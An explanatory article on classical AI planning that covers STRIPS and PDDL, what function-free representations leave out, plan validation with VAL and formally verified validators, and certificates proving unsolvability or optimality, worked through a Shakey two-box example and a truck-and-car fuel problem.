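# Classical planning and checkable action sequences: what function-free representations guarantee and what they leave out

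## What a classical planner takes in and what it returns

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out in advance a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one. Classical planning is its oldest and best understood form. A classical planner takes in a description of the current state of the world, a description of what each available action requires and changes, and a goal. It returns an ordered list of actions or reports that it found none. Everything specific to a task, such as facts about boxes or trucks, comes from this input, so the same planner can be used for many kinds of task.

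Most classical planners accept only descriptions that list objects by name and state which relations hold among them. The language has no arithmetic, no quantities that change smoothly over time, and no way to refer to anything missing from the list. Logicians call such a language function-free. The restriction keeps the number of possible situations finite, and some questions about planning have a guaranteed answer only because of that. But many ordinary tasks involve amounts and dates, and the writer of the description has to leave these out or express them indirectly.

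### A robot and two boxes

Around 1970 a group at the Stanford Research Institute was working on Shakey, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that rolled from room to room and pushed boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, introduced its planner, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, with a situation small enough to write out in full. The robot is at place a, box B is at b and box C is at c:

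ATR(a), AT(B, b), AT(C, c)

Each of these items is an atom, a statement that a relation holds among named objects (ATR means "the robot is at"). A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In classical planning, it is the set of true atoms.

Actions come as schemas, which are templates with parameters to fill in. This one covers pushing an object k from m to n:

```
push(k, m, n)
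  preconditions:  ATR(m), AT(k, m)
  delete:         ATR(m), AT(k, m)
  add:            ATR(n), AT(k, n)
```

The preconditions must be true before the action can happen. The delete effects are the atoms that stop being true, and the add effects are the atoms that become true. A second schema, goto(m, n), moves the robot alone. Replacing a schema's parameters with names from the object list, which is called grounding, produces particular actions such as push(B, b, a). With two boxes and three places, the only possible actions are twelve push actions and six goto actions, not counting moves from a place to itself.

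Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, give the rule for computing the next state in one line:

S′ = (S − Del) ∪ Add

The new state is the old state S with the action's delete effects removed and its add effects then added. Atoms on neither list stay as they were, so the action of pushing box B doesn't need to specify that box C remains at c. Because additions come last, an atom on both lists ends up true.

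A goal is a condition on the final state. Suppose it is AT(B, a) and AT(C, a), both boxes at place a. The goal leaves the robot's position open, so any state with the boxes in the right place will do. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Here is one:

goto(a, b), push(B, b, a), goto(a, c), push(C, c, a)

After two steps the state is ATR(a), AT(B, a), AT(C, c), and after four it is ATR(a), AT(B, a), AT(C, a). If the first two steps are swapped, the plan fails at the first step, because push(B, b, a) requires the robot to be at b and it is still at a. A plan validator can detect this just by tracking the state.

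Since 1998, researchers have mostly written such descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Its core, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) calls the STRIPS subset, uses the same preconditions, add lists and delete lists. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which contains the predicates (the names of the relations) and the schemas, and a problem, which contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. In the delivery task in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), this division lets one add parcels to the initial state without changing the schemas. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (2026) still defines a STRIPS problem using this division.

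### What the description takes for granted

Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County list the usual assumptions of classical planning. The outcome of every action is certain. The agent is the only cause of change, and it has complete knowledge of the state. Each action is indivisible, so nothing can go wrong partway through it.

The notes also include the closed-world assumption, under which anything the state does not list as true is false. The two-box world has nine possible atoms, three for the robot's position and three for each box. The initial state lists only three of them, so the other six are false. This assumption is very convenient, but it means the planner cannot distinguish between something that is absent and something nobody checked for. If a third box is at b and the description omits it, the planner will plan as if that box did not exist.

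Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that when the robot Shakey carried out an early STRIPS plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the plan predicted, because of errors in the world model, the robot's movements, or both. They therefore wrote a second program, an execution monitor, which compared the world after each step with what the rest of the plan required. It could skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, or call for a new plan.

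### Formulas first, atoms later

In the original STRIPS, a state was a set of arbitrary formulas of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A state could therefore contain not only atoms like AT(B, b) but also general laws, such as that an object can't be in two different places at once. Preconditions could also be formulas, and a theorem prover checked whether they followed from the current state.

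The STRIPS design was a reaction to Cordell Green's 1969 attempt to do planning entirely by theorem proving. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained in *STRIPS* that Green's system needed special axioms for everything that an action does *not* change, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. After every move, the program might have to prove again that box B was where it had been. This is called the frame problem. According to *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics* (2023), the proof methods of the time were also very inefficient, and the field moved towards specialized representations such as STRIPS. STRIPS computed the next state outside logic, with the add and delete lists, and used the theorem prover only for questions about a single state.

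Removing atoms from a set of atoms is much easier to understand than removing formulas from a set of formulas. Suppose that a state contains "B1 is next to B2", which the program inferred from the positions of the two boxes. If the robot pushes B1 away, the positions change, but the inference remains in the state even though it is now false. To fix this, Fikes and Nilsson treated some predicates as primitive and stored, with every other formula, the primitive facts that it rested on. Their 1970 design also had a blunt safety rule that deleted every clause containing an atom, negated or not, that matched the delete list. Taken literally, this rule would delete the law that nothing can be in two places at once. The law mentions AT, so it would be lost the first time the robot pushed a box.

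By 1993 Fikes and Nilsson were calling their own answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and they pointed to Vladimir Lifschitz's 1987 work for a satisfactory account of what the operators mean. Erol and colleagues cite the difficulty of giving a well-defined semantics as a reason later researchers restricted the operators, typically to lists of atoms. The value of a checked plan depends on Lifschitz's central theorem. Under this theorem, if the initial description is true of the world and each operator's lists are true of the action they describe, then any sequence the bookkeeping accepts can be carried out, and the final description is also true. Abdulaziz and Lammich formalized this theory in a proof-checking program in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*. One condition in the proof file, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, is that add lists contain only atoms.

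Whoever writes the schemas is now responsible for upholding the general laws. Foo, Peppas and Zhang show this with toy blocks in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*. An action takes block d off block f and puts it on the table. If the update skips the delete effect, the new state lists d as both on the table and on f, and lists f as having nothing on it. Nothing in the state rules this out, and a planner would continue planning from it.

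### Four things that "function-free" leaves out

Restricting operators to atoms does not yet make a language function-free. An atom can contain a compound name, and the 1971 paper has one: it places a box at a+Δ, a point some distance from a. The definitions of Erol and colleagues allow such names too. Function-free planning is a further restriction, and it excludes several things at once:

- Function symbols that build endless terms: from 0 and "successor" come successor(0), successor(successor(0)) and so on forever.
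- Object-valued functions: "the block on top of A" picks out a listed object through its relation to another.
- Numeric variables with arithmetic: a jug holds three litres, and pouring adds two.
- Continuous change: a battery's charge falls steadily for as long as a rover is driving.

Excluding endless terms has very different consequences from excluding object-valued functions. Erol and colleagues proved that once a language has endless terms, no program can always tell whether a plan exists, but few everyday tasks need such terms. Object-valued functions are easy to replace with relations if they only ever return objects from the list. For example, the relation on(x, A) can express "x is the block on top of A", though the description gets longer.

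In *PDDL2.1*, their extension of PDDL for the 2002 planning competition, Fox and Long (2011) left out object-valued functions for two reasons. They worried that applying functions to objects might produce new objects, so that the set of objects would no longer be finite. They also worried that moving a block could change which block "the block on top of A" refers to, even though no action explicitly changed that expression.

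Numbers are a bigger loss, because so many tasks involve budgets, loads or fuel. Fox and Long allowed numbers, but only as values attached to objects, never as arguments of actions. Their language can't express an action like "fly at altitude x" unless x has a finite range. Their practical reason was that many planners ground all the schemas before searching, which is feasible only if the list of actions is finite. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) also relies on finite domains, so that its method can do all reasoning in propositional logic, which treats each statement as a whole that is either true or false. The paper notes that typical planning problems assume finite domains anyway.

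A classical plan assumes that the world changes only at the instants when actions occur. Continuous change, such as a battery draining during an action, violates this assumption, which is more basic than the choice of symbols. Fox and Long defined a level of their language for continuous change, but the competition did not use it because the planners of 2002 were not advanced enough.

### Finding a plan

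Classical planning is a search through a graph. Each state is a point, each action is an arrow from one state to the next, and a plan is a path from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. The two-box world has 27 reachable states, and a program can try them all. With ten boxes and ten places there are a hundred billion, so planners choose where to look next using a heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. STRIPS already had a heuristic that took account of the number of goals remaining. Modern planners compute theirs automatically from the description, for any domain. The planner FF, which *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes and extends, gets its estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions have no delete effects. Suppose that both boxes must end up at a, as before, and the robot at b. The real problem takes five actions,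 because the robot has to go back to b at the end. In the easier version, the robot counts as being at b forever once it has been there, so four actions are enough. This estimate is one action too low, but it is still useful and takes much less computation than the true answer.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A program that always answers "no plan found" is sound but not complete. When there are finitely many states, a search that records the states it has visited and discards nothing must eventually stop, either at the goal or with no states left to explore, and is both sound and complete. A heuristic that only changes the order of the search preserves both properties, but one that makes the planner permanently discard states can make it incomplete, as can a time limit.

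Both properties hold only relative to the description of the problem. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real-world problem can produce a STRIPS-like model with no solution, or one whose solutions are wrong for the real problem. A sound planner will return those wrong solutions because they are valid in the model.

### Why check a plan before acting

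In his foreword to *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990), Nilsson described the essential part of planning as thinking about the consequences of actions "before being forced to experience them". This is useful to someone building an AI agent, a program that takes actions on a user's behalf. Suppose an agent has to move a file to a new server, and it proposes to delete the file from the old server and then copy it across. Each step looks reasonable alone, and an agent that acts one step at a time discovers the mistake only after the file is gone. A checker that works through the whole sequence finds, before anything is deleted, that the plan is invalid because the first step removes the file that the second step needs to copy.

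How much this matters depends on whether mistakes can be undone. *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, a report edited by Swartout, gives medical and military systems as cases where nobody can proceed blindly and hope to recover from blunders. The report argues for methods that handle uncertainty. Classical planning assumes there is none, so a valid classical plan is only part of what such systems need. Checking a plan is still very convenient for agents built on language models, neural networks trained to produce text, because the check uses only the plan and the description of the actions. It works equally well whether the plan came from a sound planner, a person or a language model that guessed.

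## Two vehicles and three fuel levels: how a plan is checked

Fox and Long illustrate PDDL with a transport problem small enough to check by hand. A truck and a car move among Paris, Berlin, Rome and Madrid, and driving uses fuel. The basic language has no numbers, so fuel levels are represented by three more named objects, full, half and empty, rather than by a quantity in litres. Two atoms put these levels in order: next(full, half) and next(half, empty).

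The truck starts in Rome with half a tank, and the car starts in Paris with a full one. The goal is to have the truck in Paris and the car in Rome. Each vehicle has its own roads:

- truck: Rome to Paris, Rome to Berlin, Berlin to Paris
- car: Paris to Berlin, Berlin to Rome, Rome to Madrid

Each road is written as an atom, such as accessible(truck, Rome, Paris), which covers one direction only. The PDDL of the time had no settled way to state a general rule like "every road also runs backwards", so anyone who wants two-way roads has to list both directions.

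### One schema, 288 actions

The domain has a single action schema:

```
drive(v, from, to, before, after)
  preconditions:  at(v, from), accessible(v, from, to),
                  fuel(v, before), next(before, after)
  delete:         at(v, from), fuel(v, before)
  add:            at(v, to), fuel(v, after)
```

The last two parameters are the truck's fuel levels before and after the trip. A function-free schema can't express "one level below the current one", so it takes both levels as parameters and uses the next relation to make sure that one follows the other. Every line of a plan must therefore name both levels, even though the second can be inferred from the first (a truck with half a tank will be empty after the trip).

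Grounding gives 2 vehicles × 4 origins × 4 destinations × 3 levels before × 3 levels after, which is 288 actions. Without parameter types, any of the nine objects could fill any of the five places. That would give 59,049 actions, including meaningless ones with Berlin as the vehicle and the car as the origin.

Most of the 288 actions are still nonsense, such as driving the car from Madrid to Madrid while its tank goes from empty to full. The schema never adds or deletes an accessible or next atom, so a program can test those two preconditions once, before any search. Six roads combined with two fuel steps leave 12 actions. Planners routinely filter actions this way. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that creates only actions whose unchanging preconditions hold in the initial state, much as the popular planner Fast Downward does.

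That leaves 14 atoms to track, eight for the vehicles' positions and six for their fuel. Fourteen atoms allow 16,384 states, but most of those put a vehicle in several cities at once or in none. From the given start, only nine states can occur, and only four of the 12 actions ever become possible. The car can't get to Madrid, for example, because it always arrives in Rome with an empty tank.

### Checking a plan line by line

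Here is a plan for the problem:

```
1. drive(truck, Rome, Paris, half, empty)
2. drive(car, Paris, Berlin, full, half)
3. drive(car, Berlin, Rome, half, empty)
```

A validator starts from the initial state and works down the list. For step 1 it looks for four atoms: at(truck, Rome), accessible(truck, Rome, Paris), fuel(truck, half) and next(half, empty). All four are there, so it deletes the truck's old position and fuel level and adds the new ones. It does the same for steps 2 and 3. Leaving out the roads and the order of the fuel levels, which never change, the states are:

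```
start:         at(truck, Rome),  fuel(truck, half),  at(car, Paris),  fuel(car, full)
after step 1:  at(truck, Paris), fuel(truck, empty), at(car, Paris),  fuel(car, full)
after step 2:  at(truck, Paris), fuel(truck, empty), at(car, Berlin), fuel(car, half)
after step 3:  at(truck, Paris), fuel(truck, empty), at(car, Rome),   fuel(car, empty)
```

The last state contains at(truck, Paris) and at(car, Rome), so the goal holds and the plan is valid.

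Now suppose that a planner sends the truck through Berlin instead:

```
1. drive(truck, Rome, Berlin, half, empty)
2. drive(truck, Berlin, Paris, half, empty)
```

Both roads exist. Step 1 passes and leaves the truck in Berlin with an empty tank. Step 2 requires fuel(truck, half), which step 1 deleted, so the validator rejects the plan there. Changing the fuel levels in step 2 doesn't help. If step 2 starts from empty, it matches the truck's tank but needs an atom such as next(empty, full), and no level comes after empty.

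Checking the valid plan took 14 lookups: four for each of the three steps and two for the goal. The validator didn't have to create the 288 actions, or even the 12, because it fills in the schema only for the lines in the plan. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan, regardless of how many other plans are possible. Fox and Long call the problem tractable for this part of PDDL because a plan is finite and a program can simulate it.

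Checking a plan can still take a lot of work, even though the work is proportional to the plan's length, because a problem with a short description may need a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes a few lines to describe and more than a million moves to solve, and a validator has to check every move.

### Valid in the model, untested on the road

The check proves that the three drives are possible and achieve the goal in a world that works exactly as described, but it does not prove that the roads of Europe match that description.

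The treatment of fuel is the most obvious gap. Every trip burns exactly one level, even though Rome to Madrid is nearly twice as far by road as Paris to Berlin. The description contains no distances, and "half" is only a name that comes after "full" and before "empty". If half a real tank doesn't last from Rome to Paris, the truck will run out of fuel on the way even though its plan is valid.

A rejection depends just as much on the model. The route through Berlin failed for lack of fuel. A real driver would refuel there and carry on, but the description has no schema for refuelling, so no valid plan can include it.

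The writer could easily improve some of this by adding a refuelling schema, naming more fuel levels, and replacing `next` with a relation that lists, for each road, the level a vehicle ends on from each starting level. Longer roads could then use more fuel, but the list of atoms would be much longer. The validator wouldn't need to change, but it would still check plans only against the new description.

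Simple mistakes in the description also matter, and the vehicle example contains one. In the published paper, the line that gives the truck its direct road reads "acessible truck Rome Paris" (Fox and Long clearly meant "accessible"). A human reader corrects this without noticing, but a program that accepts unknown names would store it as a different relation, one that no action uses. The truck would then have no direct road to Paris, 10 actions would pass the filter instead of 12, and the problem would have no solution, because the truck has fuel for only one trip. A stricter program would stop at the undeclared name, but it would not detect a correctly spelled entry for a road that doesn't exist.

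Errors of the second kind get into serious benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues found one in the training problems for the 2023 International Planning Competition's learning track, in a domain where robots move around a tiled floor. The initial state of one problem placed a robot on a tile and also listed that tile as clear, so a validator would have accepted a plan that moved a second robot onto the occupied tile. Their program caught the error because it tests assumptions about each domain that ordinary PDDL doesn't enforce. The organizers have since corrected the file. Such tests are useful, but a person or program must first identify the assumptions to test.

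### VAL and its advice

The 2002 planning competition produced about 5,000 plans, too many to check by hand. Drew McDermott, who released PDDL in 1998, had already written a simple validator for plans that are plain sequences, but the 2002 competition also allowed numbers and actions that overlap in time. Fox, Long and their colleague Richard Howey at the University of Strathclyde developed VAL to check plans with these features. It has been the standard plan validator ever since, and later versions can also handle some kinds of continuous change.

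Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, give a second reason for having such a tool. A language like PDDL has a formal definition, but few people read formal definitions in detail, and fewer understand them fully. With a validator, someone unsure what a construct means can write a small plan and see whether the program accepts it. A common validator also keeps planners consistent. Two planners proved sound may still disagree about which plans are valid, because each proof relies on its authors' reading of the language.

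VAL can also produce advice on fixing an invalid plan, which is more helpful than a bare "invalid" when the plan is long. It works through the failed precondition piece by piece. For a single missing atom, the advice is to make it true. For conditions joined by "and", VAL lists the ones that don't hold, all of which need fixing. For conditions joined by "or", it lists alternatives, at least one of which needs fixing.

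For the truck stuck in Berlin, these rules produce the advice to make fuel(truck, half) true before step 2. That means getting some fuel, which is sensible. But if the second drive had been written as going from empty to full, the missing atom would be next(empty, full), and the same rules would produce the advice to make that true, which no action can do. The advice identifies the precondition that the state doesn't satisfy, but not which actions could make it true or what else those actions would disturb. In the worst case, finding that out is as hard as planning from scratch. Howey and colleagues intended the advice mainly for people who write plans themselves and revise them after each report, and they used it this way in work on operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2.

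### A validator with a proof

If a plan is executed once the validator accepts it, a bug in the validator could let a bad plan through. VAL is a C++ program with many speed optimizations, which make it hard to see whether the code matches the definition of PDDL. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, in Common Lisp, aiming to stay close to the definition, but it is much slower.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in both VAL and INVAL. The most alarming one made VAL confuse different atoms. If an action required P(OA, OB) and the state contained only P(O, AOB), VAL treated the precondition as satisfied, possibly because both atoms read POAOB without punctuation. They used this bug to construct examples in which VAL accepted an invalid plan. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action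 without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried. INVAL could run forever on domains with circular type references.

Apart from the crashes, none of these bugs had shown up on the competition benchmarks, even though people had been running VAL on them for years. Benchmarks use a limited set of names and constructions, so a tool can handle all of them correctly and still fail on a new domain.

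Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore wrote a third validator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it, and a small core, the kernel, checks every inference. The rest of Isabelle is large and may contain bugs, but at worst they cause the kernel to reject a proof, and they can't turn a false statement into a theorem.

The first step was to write the usual definition of a valid plan in a form that a theorem can refer to, without worrying about speed. The complete specification takes 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 163 lines of code for INVAL and 224 for VAL. The comparison is rough because the three tools support different features, but 50 lines is short enough for a sceptical reader to read through.

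Mathematical definitions don't necessarily run as programs, and the ones that do may be slow. So the next step was to write a faster version, with efficient data structures in place of abstract sets, and prove that it always gives the same answer as the definitions. The final theorem states that the program accepts a problem and a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. This rules out both kinds of error that VAL had made, accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one. Isabelle then generated the executable code.

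The result was fast enough for ordinary use. On most benchmark domains its running times were close to VAL's. In a domain with some of the slowest checks, its longest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's longest, while INVAL's took nearly a hundred times as long.

The theorem does not rule out every error. The parser, which turns a PDDL file into data for the proved program, has no proof, and neither does the code that prints the verdict. If the parser misread a precondition, the validator would give a correct answer to the wrong problem. The definition could also be wrong. To guard against this, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several theorems that should hold if the definition is right, including a version of Lifschitz's result about when STRIPS bookkeeping is faithful to the actions it describes. They also left out a feature of PDDL's type system because its meaning was unclear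 and existing validators seemed to handle it in different ways.

This validator covers the core of PDDL and a few extensions, but not numeric variables or actions that take time. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller) later presented a verified validator for plans with timed actions. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) provides verified checkers for the STRIPS part of PDDL and for the format Fast Downward uses internally.

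### Why the planner can go unchecked

Proving the planner correct instead would be much more work, because planners are large programs that their developers keep modifying for speed. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, remark that almost no planner is free of implementation errors. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove a standard search algorithm and several heuristics correct, and described this as a first substantial step towards a verified heuristic planner. They left the program that reads and grounds PDDL files for future work.

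A trusted validator makes most of that effort optional. The only thing the validator needs from the planner is its list of actions. The planner can use a heuristic that nobody understands, and if a bug makes one plan in fifty invalid, the validator will reject those plans. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan as its own certificate, meaning evidence that an independent program can use to verify the planner's answer. Developers can therefore make the planner faster or more complicated without asking anyone to trust the new version.

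Proof assistants work on this principle, so it also applies to programs that write plans. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a planning program for each of 13 domains, along with a proof that the program's plans are valid for every problem that meets stated conditions. Lean's kernel accepted the proofs for 12 of the domains. This removes the need to trust the language model, but a person still has to check that the conditions describe the intended problems.

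An independent check is useful even when the planner comes with proofs. Pereira and colleagues have machine-checked proofs for their planner's grounding and search, but they still ran VAL on every plan in their experiments, and it accepted them all. Their proofs don't cover the planner's PDDL parser, Lean's compiler, or whether their Lean definitions match PDDL. VAL reads the original files with separate code, so a parsing error in the planner would go undetected only if VAL had a similar one. Neither program can detect that a road is missing from the files themselves.

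A validator needs a plan to check. If a buggy planner reports that the truck and the car can't reach their destinations, there are no actions to simulate, and the report may be false. A plan with pointless detours will pass as long as every step is possible and the goal holds at the end. A checker needs a different kind of evidence to verify that no plan exists, or that no shorter one does.

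## Proving that no plan exists or that a plan is the shortest

The claims that no plan exists and that no shorter plan exists are both about every possible sequence of actions. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) points out that when a planning competition for unsolvable problems was held in 2016, no tool could check a planner's report that a problem was unsolvable. The organizers therefore discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a problem's whole domain if it wrongly reported that problem as unsolvable.

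### A set of states that no action can leave

Take the two vehicles again, with the same starting positions, and change the goal to at(car, Madrid). The car's only route runs through Berlin and Rome, which takes three trips, and a full tank covers two. A person sees at once that the goal is impossible. To turn this into something a program can check, list the situations that the car can get into:

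- in Paris with a full tank
- in Berlin with half a tank
- in Rome with an empty tank

Consider the set of all states in which the car is in one of these situations, wherever the truck is. The initial state is in the set, and no state in the set has the car in Madrid. No action leads out of the set either. Of the 12 actions that survived the filter, six move only the truck. Four of the car's six actions can't be applied in any state in the set, because they require conditions such as the car being in Rome with half a tank. The other two take the car from Paris to Berlin and from Berlin to Rome, and both end inside the set. So no sequence of actions, however long, gets the car to Madrid.

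Eriksson and colleagues call such a set an inductive certificate. Write I for the initial state and S[A] for all the states that one action can reach from a state in S. The set S then has to meet three conditions:

1. I is in S.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. S[A] ⊆ S.

A set of states S certifies that no plan exists if it contains the start state, contains no goal state, and no action leads out of it. Any sequence of actions from the start would stay in S, so it could not reach a goal. Every unsolvable problem has at least one such certificate, the set of all states reachable from the start.

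The set can be much larger than that. The one for the car contains 384 of the 16,384 combinations of atoms, although only nine can occur. Most of the others make no sense, such as those with the truck in two cities at once. Including them is harmless because the third condition covers them too, and it keeps the description short because the truck doesn't have to be mentioned. The description has to be stricter about the car. "In Paris with a full tank" must also mean "in no other city and at no other fuel level", because the action schema doesn't rule out a car that is in Paris and Madrid at the same time.

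The proof of impossibility holds only for the three-level fuel model. With a fourth level between half and empty, the car would arrive in Rome with enough fuel for one more trip. With a refuelling schema, filling the tank in Rome would lead to a state outside the set, and a checker would reject the certificate at that action. A mistake in the description can also result in a valid certificate. For instance, a planner could prove that Fox and Long's problem with the misspelled road is unsolvable.

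### Checking the set without listing it

Realistic problems have far too many states to list, so the planner describes the set with a logical formula φ whose variables are the atoms. The first two conditions are simple tests on this formula. For the third, the checker goes through the actions one at a time. It makes two copies of every variable, one for the state before the action and one for the state after, and writes the action as a formula τ that links them: the preconditions are true before, the add effects are true after, the delete effects are false after, and every other atom keeps its value. Then it tests whether

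φ ∧ τ ⊨ φ′

that is, whether a state in the set, followed by this action, always gives another state in the set (φ′ is φ written with the "after" variables).

This test can take exponential time for arbitrary formulas, so Eriksson and colleagues allow only kinds of formula that can be tested quickly. One is the binary decision diagram, which stores a formula as a branching series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. With this restriction, the checking time grows polynomially with the size of the certificate and the problem.

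All of this relies on the state being a finite list of true-or-false variables. A program then has finitely many variables to copy and actions to test, and each test is a question in propositional logic, which the program can always settle. A tank's level in litres could take infinitely many values, and the formulas would need arithmetic to describe it.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that, for most kinds of planning, the certificate can be exponentially long in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

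The first practical results were mixed. Eriksson and colleagues modified the planner Fast Downward to write certificates and ran it on 702 unsolvable problems, with 30 minutes for the planner and four hours for the checker. With hmax, a heuristic that ignores delete effects and uses the highest cost of any goal atom as its estimate, the ordinary planner proved 212 problems unsolvable. The certifying version finished 136 of them, and the checker accepted 123 of those certificates, which left more than 40% of the ordinary planner's results unchecked. With merge-and-shrink, a heuristic that groups similar states together to get a smaller problem, the corresponding figures were 223, 191 and 155. The losses came from time and memory limits.

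### Building the proof in steps

It is also hard to find out why a single set fails the check. And a planner that uses two heuristics may need a different kind of formula for each, with no efficient way to merge them. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaced the single set with a proof made of small steps about dead states, which are states that no plan passes through. A state is dead if it can't be reached from the start or if the goal can't be reached from it.

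On the Madrid problem, a forward search with hmax would explore six of the nine reachable states. It would discard the other three, those with the car in Rome and an empty tank, because the heuristic gives them an infinite distance to the goal. The proof follows the search:

1. Let D be the set of states in which the car is not in Madrid and its tank is neither full nor half full. The car can't move in any of these states, so no action leads out of D, and D contains no goal state. D is dead.
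2. Let E be the six explored states. Every action from E leads to a state in E or D, and E contains no goal state. E is dead.
3. The initial state is in E, so it is dead. Every plan passes through the initial state, so no plan exists.

The checker tests facts about particular sets, such as "every action from E leads to E or D", using formulas as before. For the rest, it only confirms that each step matches one of 11 fixed rules and that earlier steps supply what the rule needs. *Proof System for Certifying Unsolvability* contains a machine-checked proof that the rules never lead to a false conclusion and suffice for every unsolvable problem.

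Because each step can use its own kind of formula, the method works for more planners. It also did better on nearly every count when Eriksson and colleagues ran both kinds of certificate on 697 unsolvable problems:

| Search method | Solved without certificates | Single sets: written, accepted | Stepwise proofs: written, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 211 | 135, 125 | 168, 167 |
| merge-and-shrink | 230 | 200, 163 | 191, 184 |
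| h² (finds pairs of atoms that can't both become true) | 183 | not tested | 177, 177 |
| merge-and-shrink and h² together | 204 | not supported | 199, 195 |
| clause learning (learns from dead ends during the search) | 385 | not supported | 386, 383 |

With clause learning, the certifying version solved one more problem than the ordinary version. Proofs for merge-and-shrink were often much smaller than the corresponding sets, in one extreme case 60 KiB compared with 19.2 GiB, but generating them tended to require more memory.

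The rules also allow reasoning backwards from the goal. To reach Madrid, the car must leave Rome with some fuel, so it must have left Berlin with a full tank, and no action can put a car in Berlin with a full tank. This argument assumes that a car has only one fuel level at a time. The schema doesn't state that, so a formal proof has to establish it separately.

In the experiments, the checker rejected the clause-learning planner's proofs in two domains because of an omission of this kind. Eriksson and colleagues found that the program computed a stronger heuristic than the one defined in its published paper. The stronger heuristic also used pairs of atoms that can't be true together, and the proofs passed once they included those pairs. The problems were in fact unsolvable, so comparing the planner's answers with the known ones would not have revealed the discrepancy.

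### Proving that no plan is cheaper

Optimal planners guarantee a plan of the lowest possible cost, which is the shortest plan if every action costs 1. The three-drive plan that takes the truck to Paris and the car to Rome is an example. Proving that no shorter plan exists requires only a small addition to the idea of an inductive set.

Each state scores one point if the car is in Berlin, two if it is in Rome, and one more if the truck has left Rome. The score starts at zero and each action raises it by at most one, so the number of actions taken is never less than the score. Every goal state has a score of three, so every plan has at least three actions.

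Dold and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a general format. Their certificate describes a set of pairs, each containing a state and the cost of reaching it. To show that no plan costs less than B, it must prove that the set contains the initial state at cost zero, that applying any available action to a pair in the set and adding the action's cost gives another pair in the set, and that every goal state in the set is paired with a cost of at least B. A validator such as VAL separately confirms that the planner's own plan works and costs exactly B. The same format proves that a problem is unsolvable when B is set higher than any plan could need.

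The certificate uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. The goal of the vehicle problem becomes

at(truck, Paris) + at(car, Rome) ≥ 2

and further 0-or-1 variables hold the binary digits of the cost. A proof derives new inequalities from old ones, for example by adding two together, or by dividing one and rounding up. From 2x + 2y ≥ 3, division by 2 gives x + y ≥ 2, because x + y has to be a whole number. An existing program called VeriPB checks these steps and doesn't need to be adapted to planning.

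Dold and colleagues show how to get the certificate from A*, the most common search algorithm in optimal planning. At each step, A* explores the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The estimate must never be too high. When A* finds a plan of cost B, it has explored every state that could have led to a cheaper one, and it has left other states unexplored because their sum was already at least B. The planner logs a reason for each state as it searches, and the heuristic must supply a proof that its estimate was not too high. B is unknown until the search ends, so the planner puts placeholders in the log and fills them in afterwards.

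By their analysis, logging slows the planner by no more than a constant factor if the heuristic is a pattern database, which stores exact distances in a simplified version of the problem. With hmax the slowdown can be greater, because each estimate needs a proof that covers every action, and for some actions the work grows with the number of atoms. These results are theoretical, and even a constant factor could be inconvenient. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, has since proved in Isabelle that a valid certificate guarantees the bound and that A* yields one. Isabelle's kernel checks the proofs regardless of who writes them. According to the published entry, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, the AI models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash did the formalizing with a person steering, and then Claude Fable 5 continued with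 little help.

*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) reports measurements for an earlier kind of optimality certificate, using two methods. The first adds a budget to the problem, one unit below the cost of the plan, and requires a proof that the new problem is unsolvable. This reuses existing tools but can be extremely slow. Suppose that a planner has to turn on 20 lights with 20 switches. With a good heuristic, A* finds a plan after exploring 20 states. With a budget of 19, the same heuristic doesn't detect that the budget will run out until it nearly has, so the search has to go through more than a million combinations of lights.

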